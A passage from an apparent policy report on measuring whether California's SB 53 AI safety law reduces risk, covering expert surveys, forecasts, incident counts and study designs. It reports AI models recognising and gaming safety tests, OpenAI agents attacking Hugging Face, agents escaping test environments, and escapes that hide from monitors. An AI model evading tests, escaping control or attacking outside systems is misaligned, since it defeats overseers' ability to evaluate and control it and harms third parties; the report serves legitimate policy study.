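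Other surveys have similar limits. In 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 statements of good practice, and 51 replied. *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (Reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025) reports that two outside reviewers rated the survey highly and found its broad consensus useful, but pointed to sampling bias. Participants in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* generally agreed that several parties should set thresholds, but were divided on how to set them. SB 53 instead leaves each company to set its own thresholds.

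### A larger and gloomier panel

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. They estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, far above the thresholds in SB 53.

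The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. With "pragmatic mitigations", five risks remained above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. All 24 stayed above 5%. Companies already had voluntary frameworks, so the panel evidently did not expect them to be enough. However, the experts judged the mitigations as a group, so their answers can't isolate the effect of a publication duty.

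These figures look very inconsistent with a yearly epidemic risk of 0.3%. The gap is partly because Saeri and colleagues covered many more harms, including financial losses and damage to democracy, and partly because they report means while the biology studies report medians. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is nearly 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

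### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, is the nearest thing to a collective scientific judgement on frameworks. Bengio and colleagues describe the spread of frameworks in 2025 as an expansion of industry commitments, which leaves open how much safer companies became. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it neither endorses nor rejects mandatory publication.

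Its account of the evidence explains why the effect of frameworks is uncertain. Testing before release has become less reliable because models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. If-then rules depend on such tests. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the company's framework does not trigger the safeguard, and the company can release a dangerous model without breaking its promises. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls global risk management frameworks "still immature" and points to significant gaps in the evidence.

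### How far to trust the numbers

Forecasters disagree widely about the risk of a large outbreak. The middle half of the panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed gave estimates from 0.005% to 1% a year, a 200-fold range, before learning the result of the laboratory trial. A safeguard that halved the risk of an epidemic killing 100,000 people would save an average of 2.5 lives a year at the low end of that range and 500 at the high end. A legislator could reasonably reject or require an expensive safeguard depending on which estimate they accept.

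Specialists also tend to be more worried than generalists. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier forecasting exercise, superforecasters generally gave lower chances of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did. The exception was natural pathogens, where the medians were close, at 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for experts. Specialists may know of dangers that generalists overlook, or people who fear biological attacks may be more likely to become specialists.

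The laboratory trial gives some reason to side with the generalists, since superforecasters came closest to the result. The 15 most accurate forecasters, ten of them superforecasters, also gave a lower median risk of a large outbreak, 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after. But the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant. Predicting how many novices will finish a task is also very different from predicting an epidemic, and epidemics of this kind are too rare for anyone to have a track record of predicting them.

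Conditional forecasts can overstate how much a policy would reduce risk. An expert who imagines a world in which major economies require DNA screening may also imagine governments that watch for outbreaks and take biological threats seriously. The expert's lower risk forecast then reflects all of these differences, and passing the screening law alone would reduce the risk less.

The case for using such estimates anyway is that decisions can't wait for outcome data. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for biological catastrophes, despite the disagreement, because they reflect the careful judgement of many people with a forecasting record, access to experts and an incentive to try hard. This argument is weaker for the most serious questions, those about catastrophic pathogens. The organisers kept these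 out of the group discussions for fear of spreading dangerous information, so forecasters had less chance to learn from experts about them.

A legislator who ignores the forecasts still has to guess, and an explicit guess is easier to criticise and correct. The forecasts in the second survey fell into a much narrower range after the trial, once respondents had seen one another's answers. The estimates are also more useful for comparing measures than for determining the level of risk. Experts and superforecasters both expected DNA screening and safeguards on models to reduce the danger substantially, however large they thought it was.

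Researchers could learn more from forecasters about SB 53 by asking about near-term events that the law might influence. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that a particular company will weaken its filter for biological weapons by the end of 2027 if the law stays in force, and the chance if Congress overrides it. The difference would be a rough estimate of the law's effect, and researchers could later score the forecasts for whichever condition occurred.

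## Measurement: why the effect on catastrophes is hard to detect

Researchers may one day be able to show that SB 53 led a company to keep a filter it would otherwise have dropped. They are much less likely to be able to tell from the record of catastrophes whether the law prevented any, because catastrophes are so rare, the law covers only a handful of companies, and many other pressures on those companies changed during its first year.

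### What ten quiet years would show

In a simple example, the law either does nothing, leaving the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year, or halves it to 0.5%, and each year is independent of the others. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then 0.99^10, or about 90%, if the law does nothing, and 0.995^10, or about 95%, if it halves the risk. A decade without a catastrophe is likely in either case, so it is almost no evidence that the law works. The last column of the table shows how confident someone should be that the law works after such a decade, if they initially thought the two possibilities equally likely.

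| Ten-year record | Probability if the law does nothing | Probability if the law halves the risk | Confidence that the law halves the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 90.4% | 95.1% | 51% |
| At least one catastrophe | 9.6% | 4.9% | 34% |

A catastrophe would be more informative than a decade without one, but many people would infer too much from it. Even a law that halves the risk would leave a nearly 5% chance of a catastrophe within ten years. An investigation could reveal more than counting catastrophes, for instance if it found that the company had skipped a safeguard named in its framework.

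It would take about 585 years without a catastrophe to become 95% confident that the law halves the risk. Even if it does, the chance of going that long without one is only about 5%. A conventional statistical test would need about 4,700 years of data with the law and another 4,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Halving the risk is also an optimistic assumption. In the earlier illustrative calculation, the risk fell by only 3%, from 1% to 0.97% a year, which would raise the probability of a decade without a catastrophe from 90.4% to 90.7%. Researchers could measure the effect of drinking-water reports because utilities committed thousands of violations. They will never have a comparable number of AI catastrophes to study, because research on disclosure laws would not continue after that many.

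### What companies would have done anyway

Behaviour is easier to observe than catastrophic risk, but researchers also need to know what a company would have done without the duty to publish. Anthropic introduced its filter for biological weapons in May 2025, so SB 53 did not cause the company to invent it. The law might still be the reason a model released in 2027 has the filter, if Anthropic would otherwise have dropped it by then. Nobody can directly observe what Anthropic would have done, and its own managers may not know.

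Comparing the same companies before and after the law cannot separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period, and there were many in 2026.

| When | What changed for leading developers |
|---|---|
| January | SB 53 took effect |
| June | Federal export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market |
| July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |
| August | The European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
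| September | California opened its investigation of OpenAI |
| By early October | Major developers had made nonbinding safety commitments to the White House |
| November | California sued OpenAI |

Some of these changes push companies towards the same precautions as SB 53. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the White House commitments include more internal oversight and independent auditing. The article also mentions reports that a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. If audits become more common in 2027, companies might be responding to any of these pressures or preparing for the mandatory audits in Illinois.

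It is hard to tell whether a published framework caused a company's safety decision. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The pause fits OpenAI's published framework, but the attack on Hugging Face, the start of European enforcement or the prospect of lawsuits could each have prompted it.

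Rapid progress in AI makes before-and-after comparisons misleading, because they can overstate or understate a law's effect. Companies add safeguards as their models become more dangerous, so a law can seem to have caused precautions that they would have taken anyway. Risk can also rise even when a law works. If more capable models doubled the yearly risk from 1% to 2%, and the law then cut it by a third, the risk would be 1.33%, which is still higher than before the law.

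### Too few companies near the thresholds

Researchers can use companies just below a legal threshold as a comparison group for those just above it. This worked for drinking water because many similar utilities were on both sides of each size limit. SB 53 has two thresholds, 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in yearly revenue, but very few companies are close to either.

Suppose three AI companies are just above the revenue threshold and three are just below it, and they are otherwise alike. A year later, all three above the threshold have a strong filter and none of those below does. This is the most favourable result possible for the law, but it could still be due to chance. If three of the six companies would have adopted a filter regardless of the law, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all three would be above the threshold. With two companies on each side and two such adopters,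 the chance would be 1 in 6.

Real companies are also much less alike. The leading developers earn many times the revenue threshold, and they have larger safety teams, more to lose from a scandal and more dangerous models than a company earning $400 million. Some companies can choose whether the law covers them, for example by stopping a training run before it reaches 10^26 operations. A company below the revenue threshold may copy a larger rival's published framework, or write its own because customers have come to expect one. The law would then have influenced both groups, so comparing them would understate its effect.

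Outsiders often can't tell which companies a publication mandate covers. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state law's definitions of covered models and companies every year. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* says the department must consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers that company. If they could, researchers would at least have a reliable list of covered companies.

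The effect is also hard to detect by comparing states. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that New York's law takes effect a year after California's. Researchers could use such gaps to study data-breach laws because they could count identity thefts in each state. But an AI company usually sells a model with the same safeguards in both states, so California's law would protect New Yorkers a year before their own law applied.

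### Why more reports can mean fewer incidents

A law that makes companies report incidents changes the number of incidents that get reported, even if it doesn't change the number that occur. Suppose AI companies had 100 incidents in the year before a law took effect and reported 10% of them. In the year after, they had 60 and reported half. The true number fell by 40%, but the reported number tripled, from 10 to 30. Someone who saw only the reports would wrongly conclude that incidents had become more common.

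The bias can also make a company look safer than it is. If its lawyers interpret the definition of a reportable incident more narrowly, or if it monitors its models less closely, it will report fewer incidents.

Public databases mostly contain incidents that outsiders noticed. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which covers many kinds of AI system. The organisations' own monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits. Companies may detect a larger share of their failures than this, because, as Mumtaz and colleagues point out, the database probably misses many incidents that companies find and fix before anyone else hears of them.

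Incident data can also make monitoring look more effective than it is. Of the cases in which organisations detected the incident themselves, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the EU AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the other cases. But the researchers judged compliance partly by how the incident came to light, so their method explains some of the gap. Well-run organisations may also be better at both monitoring and compliance.

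OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how far counts can diverge. The company disclosed 27 losses of control to the public and, according to the state, more than 80 to investigators. Duball reports that it also sent notices to 100 outside organisations over misbehaviour by its models. These figures count different things. But California concluded that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so someone who relied only on reports under that law might find none of the cases.

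News of one incident can also lead companies to find or report others. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. Escapes may have become more common that summer, or companies may have begun searching old records for incidents they had overlooked.

Companies could correct for changes in detection by staging harmless incidents and seeing how many their monitors catch. Suppose that in one year the monitors catch 60% of staged escapes and 30 real ones, so the true number of real escapes is probably about 50. The next year they catch 90% of staged escapes and 36 real ones, which suggests a true number of about 40. Recorded escapes rose by 20% even though the estimated true number fell by 20%. The correction works only if staged escapes are about as hard to detect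 as real ones, but real escapes may be much harder to detect if the model hides what it is doing.

### Substitutes for counting catastrophes

Researchers can't use catastrophes as the outcome, so they have to measure things that happen more often and might affect the risk. A company can find some way to improve its score on any of these measures without becoming safer.

| Measure | What it tracks | How a company could improve it without becoming safer |
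|---|---|---|
| Specific commitments | How much of a framework outsiders can check and the state can enforce | Promise precisely what is easy or what it already does |
| Time from capability threshold to safeguard | How quickly the company responds to a new danger | Test later, raise the threshold or count a weak filter as a safeguard |
| Audit findings | Whether the company follows its own rules | Loosen the rules or choose a lenient auditor |
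| Near misses | How often controls fail before anyone suffers serious harm | Monitor less or define a near miss more narrowly |
| Delayed releases | Whether the company accepts a commercial cost for safety | Describe an ordinary engineering delay as a safety measure |

Specific commitments are the easiest to study, because the documents are public and the framework scores and revision counts from before the law provide a baseline. They are also the least direct measure of actual safety, because a specific commitment can still be weak, as xAI's former limit on dishonest answers shows.

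Time to safeguard is closer to what the law is meant to change, since an if-then rule is supposed to put a safeguard in place before a dangerous model reaches the public. But it is hard to decide when to start counting. If a model becomes dangerous on 1 March, and the company tests it on 1 May and adds a filter on 15 May, the company would record a response time of 14 days, even though the dangerous model went without the filter for 75 days. Having an outside team test models on fixed dates would remove much of the company's discretion over when the count starts.

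Audit findings depend on how thorough the auditor is. A first audit may find twenty departures from a framework and a more thorough second one thirty, even if the company improved in between. California's new audit scheme will also attract an unrepresentative group of companies. SB 813, signed in September 2026, creates state-approved bodies that can assess AI models for safety, but Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that it doesn't require AI companies to undergo an audit. Companies that expect a good result are the most likely to volunteer, so a comparison between audited and unaudited companies would make audits look more effective than they are.

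Near misses are probably the most useful measure, because they show how safeguards perform in practice and occur often enough to count. But the count depends heavily on how they are defined. Constantin reports that when OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53 in August, it proposed monitoring for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information. This would include an attack like the one on Hugging Face but, on a plain reading, would leave out an agent that escaped its test environment and tampered only with OpenAI's own systems, although that would also be a warning of lost control.

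Near misses also may not rise and fall with catastrophes. A company could eliminate the clumsy escapes that its monitors notice and still be exposed to a rarer, more skilful one. Researchers could test the connection by checking whether companies with more near misses later have more incidents that cause moderate harm, much as the mine researchers checked that injuries fell along with citations.

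A delayed release can be strong evidence because it costs money. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI described its new security measures as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the number of delays is a poor measure of a law's success. A company that builds its safeguards early has no reason to delay, so an effective law could lead to fewer delays. A company can also postpone a public release and keep using the model internally, where some of the danger remains.

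### What California's yearly reports will supply

California's yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowers are about to begin. The state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first incident report as due on 1 January 2027.

The incident report should show how many incidents the Office of Emergency Services reviewed, and it could break them down by type. It could also show whether incidents involved internal use of a model, since companies must state this. CalMatters (2025) expects the report to give some information about how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction. But because the state will anonymise the data, researchers won't be able to tell whether ten incidents happened at ten companies or one.

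If the first report contains few or no incidents, companies may have had few or none, may have missed some, or may have had dozens that didn't meet the definition. Lawmakers limited some categories late in the legislative process to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The report also has no baseline, because no one collected the same information before 2026.

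The yearly count of incidents can change for reasons unrelated to safety. Members of the public can report incidents confidentially through the same online portal as companies, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, requires Cal OES to review companies' reports but only allows it to review the public's, and the yearly report covers only incidents it has reviewed. A larger staff could therefore raise the count by reviewing more reports from the public.

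SB 53 also lets the Office accept compliance with a federal reporting scheme that is at least as strict as California's. The federal scheme doesn't have to require reports to California, so a company that switched to it could disappear from the state's figures even if it had as many incidents as before.

The definition may soon change. In September, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on extending it to a range of loss-of-control incidents, and the resulting November recommendations call for wider reporting. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue legislation quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If one report lists two incidents and a later one lists sixty, the new definition might explain the whole increase. The state could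 keep the figures comparable by also publishing how many of the sixty would have counted under the old definition.

The whistleblower report will be even harder to interpret. It will cover reports that the Attorney General has reviewed from employees whose job is to handle the most serious risks. If an engineer warns a manager and the company fixes the problem, the warning never reaches the Attorney General. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. Some people who see a problem may therefore have no protected way to report it. Few reports could mean that companies have few problems or that their employees are afraid to speak, and the number could rise because conditions have got worse or because employees trust the system more.

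### A study that could measure the effect

Neither the state nor outside researchers appear to have published a full plan for measuring whether SB 53 reduces risk. The Department of Technology's yearly review leads only to advice on definitions. The summary of the November recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes proposals for new powers and duties but none for evaluating the existing ones. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues hope that California's "experiment" will offer real-world evidence for federal policy, but lawmakers didn't build into the law the comparison that an experiment needs.

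A feasible study would test whether the publication duty makes companies adopt or keep safeguards, since it could not detect a change in the number of catastrophes. Its baseline would be each company's conduct from 2023 to 2025. For every major release, researchers would record which dangerous abilities the company tested for, which safeguards it planned, which were in place on release day and who approved any exceptions. Emails and meeting notes from the time would be better evidence than interviews, because managers' opinions of the law might lead them to exaggerate or play down its influence.

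Public sources can supply only a small part of that baseline. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records what companies disclosed about incident reporting shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI described formal response plans with thresholds for escalating an incident, while the institute found no information on a reporting framework at Google DeepMind. DeepMind may have had an unpublished framework, but only its internal records could show that.

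The best available comparison is probably within each company, between harms SB 53 covers and harms it doesn't. Suppose that before the law, companies had 60% of their planned safeguards against catastrophic misuse in place on release day, and the same share for ordinary fraud. Two years later, they have 80% in place for catastrophic misuse and 70% for fraud. Researchers would attribute the extra 10-percentage-point rise for catastrophic misuse to the law. The effects of lawsuits, public anger and growing budgets would cancel out if they were equal for both kinds of safeguard.

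This estimate would still have two weaknesses. The EU Code concentrates on many of the same severe risks as SB 53, so both might have contributed to the extra 10 points. Companies might also move staff from fraud to catastrophic risks, which would widen the gap partly by weakening the fraud safeguards.

Researchers would also have fewer independent observations than the number of decisions suggests. Eight companies that each make 50 decisions about safeguards a year would produce 400 decisions, but the same managers and budgets influence many of the decisions within each company. If those decisions have a correlation of 0.3, the 400 contain about as much information as 25 independent ones. Researchers could detect a large change in behaviour but would probably miss a small one.

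A randomised trial would better measure what publication adds to confidential filing. Auditors could check 20 commitments at each of the eight companies, 160 in all, leaving out any that would be dangerous to discuss in public. The state would then randomly choose half of each company's commitments, publish the auditors' detailed findings on those, and keep the findings on the rest confidential. The companies would know in advance which findings would be published, and auditors would check all 160 commitments again a year later.

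The published and confidential halves of the commitments would face the same laws, lawsuits and technical progress, so none of these could explain a difference between them. If companies kept 90% of the published commitments and 70% of the confidential ones, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference between 75% and 70% would be too small to distinguish from chance. Companies might neglect confidential commitments to concentrate on published ones, so researchers would also need to compare the confidential half with its earlier record.

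Both studies would measure the same three outcomes, chosen before researchers see any data: the share of promised safeguards in place on release day, the time between a model reaching a capability threshold and the matching safeguard being in place, and the number of near misses, adjusted for how likely they were to be detected. An outside team should also test every safeguard with the same set of attacks, because a company could otherwise keep all its promises with filters that don't work.

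Researchers could not do this from public documents, and SB 53 doesn't give them access to anything else. It requires companies to keep redacted passages for five years, but not the test logs, drafts and messages that would show why they made a decision. A legislature that wanted an evaluation would first have to make companies preserve those records, preferably before new rules take effect. It would also need evaluators who are not chosen or paid by the companies. The executive order asked for advice on placing independent verification bodies inside AI companies, and these bodies could collect the data for researchers if the law let them share it. The randomised trial would need legislation too, because companies would have to accept publication of findings that SB 53 lets them keep private.

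The results would measure the share of cases in which publication causes a company to adopt a safeguard, the least certain number in the earlier illustrative calculation. Estimating how much those safeguards reduce the chance of a catastrophe would still require trials of the safeguards and expert forecasts.
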